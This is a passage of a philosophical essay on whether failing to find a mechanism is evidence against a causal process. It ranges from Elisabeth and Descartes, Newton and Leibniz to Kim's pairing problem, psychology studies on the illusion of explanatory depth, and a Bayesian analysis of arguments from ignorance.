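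Descartes thought that he had such evidence, since people who rely on their senses never doubt that the soul moves the body. Elisabeth agreed that the senses show that this happens, but said they don't show how. Her experience shows that her hand rises when she decides to raise it, but not that the thing which decides has no extension. She could accept the operation claim about deciding and still reject Descartes's description of the cause, and this is close to what she did. In her letter of 1 July she suggested that the soul may have properties we don't know, and that extension may be one of them. She had already pointed out that some vapour in the body can take away a person's ability to reason, which is hard to understand if soul and body have nothing in common. Descartes had told her to feel free to attribute matter and extension to the soul, because doing so is conceiving of the soul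 as united with the body, and said she could go back to distinguishing the two afterwards. Nobody has found a reply to her July letter.

### Newton's law and its missing cause

In Descartes's physics, planets also move because something pushes them. A great whirlpool of fine matter, or vortex, carries them around the sun. Isaac Newton's *Principia* (1687) has no vortex. In modern notation, any two bodies attract each other with a force

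F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. The formula contains nothing about how the sun gets a grip on a planet.

Newton's inverse-square law of gravity makes predictions that could turn out wrong. The moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the earth as a stone at the surface, so its acceleration towards the earth should be 60², or 3,600, times smaller than the stone's. The distance a thing falls grows with the square of the time. The moon should therefore bend away from a straight path in one minute by as much as a stone falls in one second, about five metres, and Newton found that it does.

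His critics still wanted to know the cause. Newton began the *General Scholium*, which he added to the second edition in 1713, by attacking the theory that vortices of fluid carry the planets. A line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. For a fluid to carry the planets this way, the time each part of it took to circle the sun would have to grow as the square of its distance, so a part four times as far out would take 16 times as long. But a planet four times as far out takes only 8 times as long. Comets are also a problem for the theory, because they travel freely through every region of the sky, across the paths the fluid is supposed to follow.

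Newton then listed what he could infer about the cause of gravity. It reaches the very centres of the sun and planets without weakening. It acts in proportion to the quantity of matter in a body, whereas mechanical causes act in proportion to the surface they can push on. It also falls off as the square of the distance at least as far as Saturn. He inferred this from the fact that each planet's aphelion (the point of its orbit farthest from the sun) stays where it is. This is a very sensitive test. If the exponent were 2.01 instead of 2, the earth's aphelion would move forward by almost two degrees a year and circle the sun in about two centuries.

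Newton wrote in the General Scholium that he had not been able to discover the cause of gravity, and "I frame no hypotheses". For his purposes it was enough "that gravity does really exist", follows the laws he had given, and accounts for the motions of the planets and the tides. He was claiming that gravity operates according to a precise law, without claiming to know its mechanism. In the last paragraph he mentioned a "most subtle Spirit" that might pervade bodies and carry the commands of the will along the nerves, but he said that he lacked the experiments to establish how it acts.

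Others found it harder to leave the cause of gravity unexplained. In February 1693 the clergyman Richard Bentley sent Newton an outline of a sermon against atheism, which the Newton Project has published as *Original letter from Richard Bentley to Newton*. Bentley called universal gravitation a "Matter of Fact" and noted that Newton had determined nothing about its cause, but then declared that lifeless matter could not produce it and that it must come from a divine energy. Fifty years earlier, Elisabeth had imagined people making the same inference about weight, supposing an immaterial cause because they found no material one. Newton's answer was more cautious. He thought it absurd that lifeless matter should act on distant matter without an intermediary, but he left open whether the intermediary was material.

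All this evidence came from observing the sky, and nobody could move a planet to test its effect. In 1798 Henry Cavendish published an experiment that did this kind of test with lead balls. He hung a rod from a wire, with a small ball at each end of the rod, then moved two much larger balls from one side of the small ones to the other and measured how far the rod turned. By moving the large balls he showed that they attract the small ones, though he knew no more than Newton about how they do it.

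### Leibniz, Locke and the nature of matter

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz accused Newton's followers of bringing back occult qualities, the hidden powers of medieval philosophy. These often did no more than rename the effect, as when a physician says that opium makes people sleep through its sleep-inducing power. But in a letter printed in 1712, Leibniz allowed that gravity could be "occult" in the harmless sense that some unknown mechanism makes bodies fall. He objected to the idea that bodies attract each other with no mechanism at all. He thought that nobody could ever explain such attraction and that God would have to sustain it by a perpetual miracle, by which he meant anything beyond the natural powers of created things, however regularly it happens. He accepted the planets' motions themselves, and had published his own vortex theory to explain them.

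The English philosopher John Locke had started from much the same position. In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* he wrote that bodies act "by impulse, and nothing else". He took this back in the late 1690s, in his correspondence with Edward Stillingfleet, the bishop of Worcester. In a passage that Downing (2014) quotes in *Locke's Metaphysics and Newtonian Metaphysics*, Locke says that he still can't conceive of any other way for bodies to act, but that Newton's book has convinced him that it is "too bold a presumption to limit God's power" by what he himself can conceive. He no longer treated his inability to conceive of attraction as proof that bodies don't attract each other.

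Locke then used gravity to argue that matter and souls should be held to the same standard. Some people allowed that God could give an immaterial soul the power to move itself, but denied that he could give this power to matter, because they could not conceive how a solid thing would use it. Locke answered that they could not conceive how a thing that isn't solid would use it either. If they said that souls may have something in them we don't know about, he agreed, and said the same of matter. For similar reasons, Locke held that God might have given some matter the power to think, though he considered this unlikely.

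Leibniz replied in his *New Essays*, published in 1765, after both men had died. He praised Locke's piety but would not accept inexplicable powers in the ordinary course of nature. He held that a thing's qualities must arise from its nature in a way that could be explained, as shapes arise from limits on extension, and that God does not hand out qualities haphazardly. Leibniz warned that philosophers who admit attraction at a distance without making it intelligible give too much leeway to "bad philosophy", and he could not see what would then stop the scholastics from saying that everything happens through "faculties".

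The argument against attraction can be set out like this:

1. Whatever a thing does naturally follows from its nature, so anyone who fully understood that nature could see how it does it.
2. Bodies by nature act on each other only through their size, shape, motion and contact.
3. Attraction across empty space does not follow from any of these.
4. So bodies do not naturally attract each other across empty space.

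Under the first premise, something is intelligible if someone with complete knowledge could understand it. As with Malebranche's case against matter, the argument therefore depends on the second premise, that we already know everything relevant about bodies. According to Downing, Locke could accept the first premise and disagreed with Leibniz only about the second. Other scholars, like Leibniz, think Locke held that God could attach powers to matter that have no basis in its nature. Downing replies that on that reading gravity should not have troubled Locke, because he would have counted it as one more such power. Instead he wrote that gravity shows there is something in matter "that we do not understand".

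Gravity is good evidence against the second premise, because the calculations gave correct results. Downing doubts that mass, the obvious candidate for what was missing, would have satisfied Locke. Locke thought bodies must contain something that explains why they attract each other, not just a quantity that determines how strongly.

Leibniz's warning about faculties raises a fair question about what else we must accept along with gravity. We can accept gravity without accepting inexplicable powers that lack its record of successful prediction. A faculty tailored to each effect would have fit any observation, whereas a wandering aphelion would have counted against Newton. Alexis Clairaut later used Newton's law to calculate when Halley's comet would pass closest to the sun in 1759, and he was off by only about a month.

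Still, Leibniz was right that a law is not a mechanism and that physicists should keep looking for one. In Einstein's general theory of relativity (1915), mass curves space and time, and changes in gravity spread at the speed of light instead of acting instantly at any distance. This puts something between the sun and the earth, as Leibniz had demanded, though gravity still doesn't work by one body pushing another. Anyone who had refused to believe in gravity until this theory appeared would have waited 228 years from the publication of Newton's Principia.

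Gravity gives Descartes some support, because it undermines Elisabeth's premise that bodies move only when something pushes them. But unlike Newton, he had no law for calculating how far a given thought would move the animal spirits. Newton's law also depends on the distance, r, between two things, so it can't apply to a soul that has no position in space.

### The pairing problem

In 2001 the American philosopher Jaegwon Kim based an argument on this last difference. Suppose two rifles go off at the same moment and two people fall dead. What makes it true that the first rifle killed the first victim and not the second? We can answer by tracing each bullet, or by saying how far away each rifle was and where it was pointing, and both answers rely on relations in space.

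Suppose that two exactly similar souls decide at the same moment to raise an arm, and a single arm goes up. If one of them raised it, something must connect that soul, and not the other, with the arm. Distance and direction can't do this, because the souls are not in space. Kim could find no other relation that would connect them, and he concluded that immaterial souls could not cause anything in bodies. Unlike Elisabeth, he doesn't assume that causes need contact, and he would allow a soul to act on a body at a distance if the soul had a location in space.

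A dualist will want to say that the arm is part of the body united with the first soul. But this union is usually explained as the soul's ability to move that body directly and feel what happens to it. That is the causal connection Kim was asking about, so it can't also explain the connection. Descartes would say that the union is a basic notion and needs no explanation, but this leaves Elisabeth's question unanswered.

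An experiment that identified the right soul would not answer Kim's question either. If we could stop the first soul from deciding, and the arm then stayed down, we would know which soul had raised it, just as we could find out about the rifles by unloading one. Kim can accept this, but he is asking what makes it true that stopping this soul, and not its twin, would have kept the arm down.

The British dualist John Foster had answered this sort of problem before Kim wrote by suggesting that the laws of nature might link each particular mind to a particular body. The first soul could then move this body without any spatial relation to it, and could move no other body, even one exactly like it. Such laws would be very strange. Physicists know of no force that acts on one electron but not on an identical one in the same place, and the dualist would need a separate basic law for every person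 who has ever lived. These are good reasons to prefer a theory without such laws, but the laws involve no contradiction. To conclude that souls cannot move bodies, Kim needs the further premise that all basic laws are general, and the evidence for that premise comes from bodies.

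## Why familiar processes seem better understood than they are

Elisabeth and Leibniz both thought that anyone could understand how one body pushes another, and they expected other causes to be equally clear. Hume thought that a push is no clearer than any other cause. In the *Enquiry* he remarks that most people see nothing puzzling in the fall of a heavy body, the growth of plants or the way food nourishes us. They have seen these things so often, and expect the result so confidently, that they suppose they perceive the power that produces it. The same people cannot explain earthquakes and plagues, and tend to attribute them to some invisible intelligence. But Hume wrote that even in familiar events "the energy of the cause is as unintelligible as in the most unusual".

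That was a fair description of what anyone knew in 1748. Since then, geologists have learned that most earthquakes happen when rock on either side of a fault sticks, builds up strain and suddenly slips, and botanists have learned how leaves make sugar from light, water and carbon dioxide. So whether the processes we accept are now better explained than those we reject depends on who must be able to explain them and how much of the underlying mechanism the explanation must cover.

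### Where explanations stop

Even a very good explanation of a cause mentions other causes. An activity within a mechanism, such as pulling or firing, may have its own mechanism, with smaller parts and activities. In their 2000 account of mechanisms, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver say that explanation stops at activities that scientists in a field treat as basic. For example, a neuroscientist may explain a memory by the movement of charged atoms through nerve cell membranes and leave physicists to explain why charges attract.

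Stuart Glennan, another philosopher of mechanisms, makes the link between causes and mechanisms tighter. He holds that every causal claim above the level of fundamental physics is true because of some mechanism at a lower level. Critics have called this circular, since nobody can describe a mechanism without saying that its parts affect one another. Others have complained that philosophers who appeal to activities never say what an activity is. These are objections to theories of what causation is, but the fact behind them also makes trouble for anyone who decides to reject every cause whose mechanism is unknown:

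1. We should accept that C causes E only if we know the mechanism by which C produces E.
2. A mechanism consists of parts that act on one another, so anyone who describes one is making further causal claims.
3. By the same rule, we should accept those claims only if we know their mechanisms too, and so on down.
4. Nobody knows an endless series of mechanisms, so every explanation we have ends at some causal claim whose mechanism we don't know.
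5. So we should reject that last claim, then the mechanism that relies on it, and so on back up to the claim that C causes E.

Anyone who consistently rejected causes whose mechanisms they didn't understand would have to reject every cause. The argument holds whether or not nature has a fundamental level, because it depends only on the limits of our knowledge.

Exempting fundamental physics, where there is no mechanism to find, doesn't fix the rule. Ether is different, because if it stops pain, it must do so by some mechanism, and a person who can't describe that mechanism is missing something. But the rule concerns what we know, and a mechanism can exist without our knowing it. Even with the exemption, the rule would still require an unbroken chain of known mechanisms from ether's effect on a patient down to fundamental physics. Physiologists can't supply that chain for ether, and they would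 struggle to supply one for aspirin or bread.

Even if we require only that we know a process's mechanism one level down, we still have to accept some steps without knowing how they work. We can explain why watering makes seedlings grow by saying that their cells take in water and stretch, even if we can't say how the cell walls give way. We presumably accept that the walls give way because we have good evidence that they do. If that kind of evidence is enough to accept a step in the explanation, it should also be enough to accept that watering makes seedlings grow.

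The exemption is also hard to apply because people have often been wrong about which causes are fundamental. Many philosophers of Leibniz's time would have exempted pushing, which physicists can now explain. When two billiard balls meet, electrons in their surfaces repel each other, partly because of their electric charge and partly because a quantum rule keeps two electrons out of the same state. A philosopher applying the repaired rule in 1690 would have rejected gravity for lacking a mechanism but accepted pushing, which has a mechanism nobody knew at the time.

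### The illusion of explanatory depth

Most people who accept a process can't follow its explanation even one level down, though they often think they can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments from 2002 in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested this. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that they could get right only if they understood the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

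Rozenblit and Keil found that people claimed less understanding of how something works after trying to explain it than before, an effect they called the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated themselves less about facts such as capital cities, the plots of films, and procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain the effect. Other researchers have since reported it in experts and in children. In *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, Mills and Keil (2004) studied 48 children from each of three school grades.

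Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, replicated the effect but found it less specific than it looks. They had 240 people rate how well they understood six devices, explain one of them, and then rate all six again. The average rating for the explained device fell from 3.99 to 3.60, and the average for the five they had not explained fell from 3.99 to 3.45. In a second experiment, some participants explained nothing and instead copied out a description of a bedroom. Their ratings also fell, from 3.56 to 3.37, about half the drop among people who had explained something. The pattern was much the same in a third experiment, which included snow, earthquakes and trade with China.

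A person who fails to explain how a helicopter works and then lowers her rating of how well she understands zips has probably become warier about her knowledge in general, since her failure with the helicopter didn't reveal a gap in her knowledge of zips. Some of the drop in ratings also seems to come from being asked twice. The size of the drop, about half a point or less, is therefore a poor measure of how much people overestimate their understanding of any particular thing. The experiments do support the more modest conclusion that feeling one understands a mechanism is weak evidence that one does.

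They offer less support for Hume's explanation of the feeling, which was habit, because the experimenters did not compare common events with rare ones. People lowered their ratings for earthquakes too. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses a different explanation, that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how its parts work. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. This confusion might also account for Hume's contrast. A gardener knows what to do to make a plant grow and when to expect the shoots, and she could easily take this for knowing how plants grow. Nobody has that kind of practical knowledge of earthquakes. If this is right, the gardener's confidence has a sound basis, but that basis supports only the operation claim that water and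 light make plants grow.

People may also count as their own knowledge whatever they could easily look up. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests this as one cause of the illusion, and expects search engines and AI systems to make it worse. Although people who do this misjudge what they themselves know, it is still reasonable to accept a process because somebody else understands it. According to Keil (2012), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, scientists' understanding may be about as patchy as laypeople's, and science succeeds partly because scientists learn to draw on what others understand.

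A person who accepts that zips work but rejects some reported cause can therefore answer a charge of inconsistency by saying that she understands neither, but engineers understand zips and nobody understands the other. This is a better reason for doubt than her own puzzlement, but it would still have led her to refuse ether as an anaesthetic in 1846, and would have led people for most of human history to doubt that plants grow.

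### What people look for in a cause

People seem to care about mechanisms when they judge causes. In *The role of covariation versus mechanism information in causal attribution*, Ahn, Kalish and colleagues (1995) gave people events to explain and asked what they would want to know. One event was that John had had an accident on Route 7 the day before. Participants usually asked about possible mechanisms, such as whether John was drunk or whether something was wrong with the car. They asked less often about covariation, meaning whether a possible cause and the effect occur together more often than chance predicts. An example would be asking whether other people had accidents that night.

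Ahn and colleagues tested whether mechanisms appeal to people only because they imply a covariation. For example, if John can't drive, he will crash more often than other drivers. One group rated how strong a covariation was implied by statements such as "John does not know how to drive". A second group read either the statement itself or a statement of the matching covariation, such as that John is much more likely than other people to have an accident. *Causal Mechanisms* (Johnson and Ahn, 2017) reports that people were much more willing to attribute the accident to the cause when they had read about the mechanism.

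The experiments don't show that people need to know how a cause works before they believe in it. Participants who asked whether John was drunk already knew that drinking causes crashes, and they needed facts about John to find out whether it had caused this one. The two statements in the later experiment also aren't equally good answers. "John can't drive" names something that could have caused the crash, whereas "John is more likely to crash" doesn't say what it is about John that makes him crash, much as saying that opium has a sleep-inducing power doesn't explain how it works.

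Jonathan Fugelsang and Valerie Thompson (2000) separately varied how believable a cause was and how strongly the data linked it to the effect. For example, severed brake lines are a believable cause of a car accident, but a flat tyre is not a believable reason for a car failing to start. Strong data raised people's confidence more when the cause was believable.

The same two psychologists later measured this with 171 students and an invented "substance X". In one story, the substance was an ingredient of asphalt that might be making roads slippery. In the strong data, nine of the ten towns that used it had slippery roads, and none of the ten towns without it did. In the weak data, only one of the ten towns that used it had slippery roads. On a scale from 0 to 10, strong data raised the students' ratings 5.9 points above weak data when they had read about a believable mechanism, and 5.2 points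 when they had read about an unbelievable one. The mechanism made some difference to how they used the data, but the data mattered far more. The students were also poor at judging how much their earlier beliefs had affected their answers.

People's common ways of reasoning can be wrong, so these results don't establish how much weight a mechanism should have. But a smaller response to the same data needn't be a mistake. Suppose that some data are nine times as likely if a substance causes an effect as they are if it doesn't. Someone who was 50 per cent confident that it does should now be 90 per cent confident, a rise of 40 percentage points. Someone who began at 1 per cent should end at about 8 per cent, a rise of 7 points. Both gave the data the same weight, so the second person needs to defend only the starting figure of 1 per cent.

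Sometimes knowledge of a mechanism provides that defence, and it can even reverse what an observation means. People usually take a short delay between two events as a sign that one caused the other. But Johnson and Ahn describe experiments in which participants believed the cause worked through a ball rolling down a hidden ramp. When they thought the ramp was shallow, so the ball would roll slowly, they were more inclined to see a causal connection after a long delay than after a short one. This is sensible, because a ball on a shallow ramp could not have reached the bottom after only a short delay.

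Similarly, people doubt that a flat tyre stopped an engine from starting because they know roughly how a car starts, and tyres have nothing to do with it. This knowledge justifies their low initial estimate of the probability that the tyre was the cause.

Johnson and Ahn also discuss a trial, published in 2002, in which duct tape removed warts in 85 per cent of cases, compared with 60 per cent for freezing. Many people would hesitate to believe this because they can't think of any way that tape could cure a wart, not because they know of something that prevents it, as they do with the tyre. The researchers suggested that the tape irritates the skin and so provokes the immune system into attacking the virus that causes the wart. Johnson and Ahn expect people who hear this to find the result far more believable. But the suggestion was a guess, and it added no data to the trial. Later trials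 that compared duct tape with a placebo found no clear benefit.

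## When failing to find a mechanism is evidence against a process

If someone doubts that duct tape cures warts because nobody can say how it would, she is assuming that somebody would probably know how by now if it worked. Her doubt should depend on the discovery chance, d, which is the probability that we would understand the mechanism by now if the process operated. She also needs p, her probability that the process operates before she takes into account our ignorance of the mechanism.

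Suppose for now that nobody "understands" a process that doesn't operate, and that half of 1,000 reported processes operate, so p = 0.5. If d = 0.9, people understand 450 of the 500 real processes. The other 50 are unexplained, as are the 500 that don't operate, so about 9 per cent of the 550 unexplained processes are real. If d = 0.05, people understand only 25 of the real processes, so 475 of the 975 unexplained ones are real, or about 49 per cent.

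The same reasoning works for any numbers. The probability that a process operates and we don't understand it is p(1 − d). The probability that it doesn't operate, in which case we certainly don't understand it, is 1 − p. Together these come to 1 − pd. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells us to divide the first by the total:

P(operates | not understood) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

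If d is 0, the answer is p, so our ignorance changes nothing. If d is 1, the answer is 0. For any d in between, the answer is lower than p (unless p was already 0 or 1). So if we had any chance of understanding a process, failing to understand it is always some evidence against it, though that evidence can be extremely weak.

Other evidence is easier to add if we work with odds. A probability of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1, and our ignorance multiplies the odds by 1 − d. Suppose the result of an independent experiment is 20 times as likely if the process operates as if it doesn't. With d = 0.9, our ignorance takes the odds from 1 to 1 down to 1 to 10, and the experiment brings them up to 2 to 1, a probability of about 0.67. With d = 0.05, they end at 19 to 1, or 0.95. The experiment alone would have given 20 to 1, so in the second case our ignorance lowers the probability by about a quarter of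 a percentage point.

We can multiply like this only if the experiment is independent of the search for a mechanism, and it might not be. A process with large effects is often easier both to detect and to explain. So if nobody has explained a process, any effects it has are probably small, and a striking experimental result was less likely than we thought. We also risk counting the same ignorance twice. If the woman who doubts duct tape chose a low p because she couldn't think of a mechanism, she shouldn't lower it again for that reason.

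### Explanations of things that do not happen

People do sometimes explain things that don't happen, as the duct tape researchers may have done. So let f be the probability that people would accept some explanation even if the process did not operate. We then have to let d cover wrong explanations as well as right ones, since physiologists who accepted the fat-dissolving theory of ether thought they understood a real process and didn't. The formula becomes:

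P(operates | no accepted explanation) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The lack of an explanation now multiplies the odds that the process operates by (1 − d)/(1 − f). With p = 0.5 and d = 0.9, the probability that the process operates is 0.09 if f is 0, as before, but 0.17 if f is 0.5. If f is also 0.9, the probability stays at 0.5, because people would be just as likely to have an explanation whether the process operated or not. If f is larger than d, the lack of an explanation counts slightly in favour of the process. This could happen where people who invent an effect usually invent a mechanism too, while people who find a real one by accident can't explain it.

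False explanations also make an accepted explanation weaker evidence that a process operates. If f = 0, an accepted explanation guarantees that the process operates. If f = 0.5 and d = 0.9, it raises the probability only from 0.5 to 0.64.

Psychologists have used the same mathematics to explain why some arguments from ignorance are better than others. In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) contrast "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" with "this drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects". Only the second sounds sensible. The strength of the drug argument depends on the test's sensitivity, the probability that it reveals a harmful effect if there is one, and its selectivity, the probability that it reveals none if there is none. In a search for a mechanism, d corresponds to sensitivity and 1 − f to selectivity.

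They show that, when the prior probability is 0.5, a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one if selectivity is higher than sensitivity and the two add up to more than 1. Many searches for mechanisms probably meet these conditions. If d = 0.5 and f = 0.1, finding an explanation raises the probability of the process from 0.5 to 0.83, whereas failing to find one lowers it only to 0.36.

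Hahn and colleagues also asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to judge how convincing such arguments were in invented conversations on subjects such as privatising public transport. On a scale from 0 to 10, positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27. The source mattered much more, with arguments from a reliable source averaging 5.58 and those from an unreliable one 3.21. The ratings suggest that people treat negative evidence as a matter of degree. Oaksford and Hahn had earlier concluded, in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (2004), that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound.

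A toxicity test is designed to detect a harmful effect, whereas a search for a mechanism is meant to identify the steps that lead to an effect. A good test is usually much more likely to detect an effect than researchers are to work out how it comes about. So a careful experiment that finds no effect is normally stronger evidence against the effect than the lack of an explanation is.

### What the discovery chance depends on

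A long search raises d only if the method and the instruments could have found what the researchers were looking for. *Foundations of Skeptical Theism* (Wykstra and Perrine, 2012) gives the example of a doctor who drops a hypodermic needle on the floor, picks it up, looks at it carefully, sees no viruses and gets ready to use it on your arm. Even with excellent eyesight and an hour of looking, he would have no chance of seeing a virus, though he might have a good chance with an electron microscope.

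The search also has to cover the places where the mechanism might be. Hahn and colleagues describe someone organising a staff picnic who says that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". If nobody has replied to the invitation yet, we learn almost nothing about whether Smith is coming. If everyone has replied, he is coming. A railway timetable is like the second case. It lists every stop, so the train doesn't stop at any station it leaves out. Researchers looking for a mechanism rarely have a complete list of possibilities. They may have tested every receptor they know of and still not know how many others there are.

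Complexity lowers d, and it also limits what we can learn by repeating a search. Suppose that, if a process operates, there is an 80 per cent chance that its mechanism is simple and a 20 per cent chance that it is complicated. A certain kind of study would find a simple mechanism 95 per cent of the time and a complicated one 10 per cent of the time, so d for one study is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78. If the process operates but the study fails, the chance that the mechanism is complicated rises to about 82 per cent. A second study of the same kind would then have only about a 25 per cent chance of finding the mechanism. Together, the two studies have a d of about 0.84, not much higher than the 0.78 for one. A different kind of study, better suited to complicated mechanisms, would be more informative.

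When the doubter herself doesn't understand the mechanism, the weight of that evidence depends on her expertise. She will usually understand how a process works only if someone has worked out the mechanism and she has learned about it and followed the explanation. Suppose that, if the process operates, researchers would have found its mechanism with probability 0.9, and that she understands one in twenty of the mechanisms they have found. Her chance of understanding this one is then 0.045. If she initially gave the process a 0.5 probability of operating, her failure to understand it should lower that probability to about 0.49.

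Even this small effect disappears once she finds out what the researchers know. If they understand the process, it operates, and she just hasn't learned how it works. If they don't, their failure is a reason for doubt, but hers adds nothing, because she couldn't have been expected to understand it anyway. This is why one person's failure to understand a process is usually such weak evidence against it. The exception is someone who would very probably know the mechanism, such as a specialist who has spent years studying exactly this kind.

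The illusion of explanatory depth makes this mistake easy to make. Someone who believes she could explain nine out of ten of the real processes she meets will set her personal d at 0.9, and a process she can't explain will seem to have only a 9 per cent chance of being real. If she could in fact explain only one in ten, the right figure is 47 per cent. Because she overestimates how well she understands things like zips and helicopters, she is too suspicious of a process she can't explain.

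### From "I see none" to "there is none"

Wykstra introduced his condition in 1984 to answer an argument about God by the philosopher William Rowe. Rowe described a fawn that is horribly burned in a forest fire and suffers for days before it dies. He said that however hard we try, we can see no good that would justify God in allowing this, so there probably isn't one. Philosophers call this a "noseeum" inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* traces the name to insects of the American Midwest so small that campers never seem to find them in their tents, even when they know the insects are there.

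Under Wykstra's condition, a person may go from "I see none" to "it appears that there is none" only if she can reasonably believe that her situation would probably be noticeably different if there were one. The doctor with the needle does not meet this condition. Justin McBrayer objected that the condition would also rule out much ordinary inductive evidence, because that evidence would often have been the same even if the conclusion had been false. Wykstra and Perrine reply that the condition is about conditional probabilities, not about what would have happened in the most similar situation where the conclusion is false. On their reading, if "probably" means more likely than not, failing to find a mechanism meets the condition only if d is above 0.5.

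But the condition applies only to what Wykstra and Perrine call "levering" evidence, which is strong enough to move a person from suspending judgement, at a probability of around 0.5, to belief at about 0.99 or disbelief at about 0.01. By the formula, a missing mechanism can produce such disbelief only if d is about 0.99, so meeting Wykstra's condition is far from enough to make it levering evidence. Ignorance of a mechanism can still be evidence when the condition isn't met. With d = 0.3, it lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.41.

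The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. He too measured the strength of evidence by comparing how probable it is on each hypothesis. His main example was a fossil intermediate in form between two living species. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we have a 1 in 100 chance of finding such a fossil if the species share an ancestor, and a 1 in 10,000 chance if they don't. Finding the fossil favours a common ancestor by 100 to 1. Not finding it favours separate ancestry by 0.9999 to 0.99, or about 1.01 to 1. The slogan is strictly false, because not finding the fossil is evidence against a common ancestor, but the evidence is so weak that ignoring it here would make little difference.

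Geologists who study the distant past sometimes rely on missing evidence even when they had little chance of finding any. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, argues that the probabilistic view can't make sense of this practice. Brewer instead justifies appeals to missing evidence on the grounds that they give scientists a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses. That may well be a good reason to make such appeals, but it doesn't give scientists a reason to disbelieve a claim. The formula can also explain part of the practice, because weak evidence adds up. If ten independent searches each had a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that all ten would miss a real process is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, so together they count almost as much as a single search with d = 0.9. This calculation doesn't apply to ten searches that all depend on the same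 incomplete rock record, because they aren't independent.

### Missing obstacles and missing rivals

If nobody knows how a process would work, there may also be nothing known that would prevent it, and that could count in its favour. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove that the lack of a good argument for a claim can lower its probability. They raise the objection that the lack of a good argument against the claim can raise its probability in the same way. They accept that this strongly restricts their argument, and that a person who considers only the missing arguments on one side will usually be ignoring relevant evidence.

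To add this to the formula, let c be the probability that, if the process did not operate, we would by now have found something that excludes it, such as a conflict with a well-tested law. For simplicity, we assume that nobody ever accepts a false explanation or a false proof of impossibility. If we have found neither a mechanism nor an obstacle, the odds that the process operates are multiplied by (1 − d)/(1 − c). With d = 0.9 and c = 0.8, an even chance falls to 33 per cent, rather than the 9 per cent we would get if c were 0. Someone who argues that physicists would surely have explained an effect by now should therefore also ask whether they would have refuted it by now if it were not real.

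Eva and Hartmann discuss an exception from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, who thought that we normally have no separate evidence against the existence of things like green goblins, and disbelieve in them simply because we have no reason to believe in them. That may be right for goblins, but it is often wrong for mechanisms, since a chemist can have specific reasons to think a reaction could not occur.

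The no-alternatives argument uses a failed search to support a theory. As Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, set it out, it runs roughly like this:

1. Scientists have a theory that fits the available data and satisfies the other requirements they have set.
2. Despite a long and energetic search, they have found no other theory that does so.
3. They would have been more likely to find another if there were many, so there are probably few.
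4. The fewer alternatives there are, the more probable it is that the theory they have will agree with future observations too.

Dawid and colleagues prove that the failed search raises the probability of the theory under a few modest conditions, such as that the scientist isn't certain there are infinitely many alternatives. The theorem doesn't establish how much the probability rises, and on that question they face the same problem as anyone who argues from a missing mechanism. Whether scientists find an alternative depends on how many there are, how difficult the problem is, how clever the scientists are, and what mathematics, computers and experiments they have. A failed search is therefore also evidence that the problem is too hard for them, and it may support that conclusion more than it supports the theory.

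Failing to find any mechanism for a process is evidence against the claim that it operates, while failing to find a second mechanism is evidence that the first is correct. In 1847 the fat-dissolving theory of ether had no rival, which by this theorem was evidence for it, but very weak evidence, because physiologists had been looking for only months. Particle physicists had a much stronger case for the Higgs mechanism, the standard account of how some particles get their mass. Dawid and colleagues report that from the 1980s physicists strongly expected experiments to confirm it, because they had found nothing else that could account for the data. They did not put much trust in any one detailed version of it. The argument gave more support to the general principle, whose rivals they had looked for thoroughly, than to the details.

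Philosophers disagree about how much this shows. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, argues that the proof begs the question, because it can't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept that theories can gain support without empirical evidence. Tushar Menon argues that the support is significant only if we choose implausible starting probabilities for the number of alternatives. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the necessary probabilities are reasonable in a successful field of research. Even if this is right, it doesn't help the argument in a field with few successes.

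### Processes beyond human understanding

There may be natural processes that people could never understand, and for these d is 0. In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that the process by which the brain produces consciousness is one of them. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never let it grasp that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are still real. McGinn thinks that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness and that we are closed to it. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain, and he doesn't think studying the brain will give us the missing concept either.

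He admits that our long failure to solve the problem is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive" evidence that we can't. The mechanism may just be hard to find, like the complicated one in the earlier calculation. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) disagrees with him on another point, arguing that we could discover and use a theory even if it never felt intelligible to us. Quantum mechanics may be an example.

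McGinn is right that processes can exist that we are unable to understand, whether or not he is right about consciousness. But this inability is not evidence for a process either, because the formula returns exactly p when d is 0. McGinn believes that brain states cause conscious states because of other evidence, such as the correlations between them. Someone who says that telepathy works by means beyond human understanding has explained why nobody has found its mechanism, but still has to show that telepathy happens.

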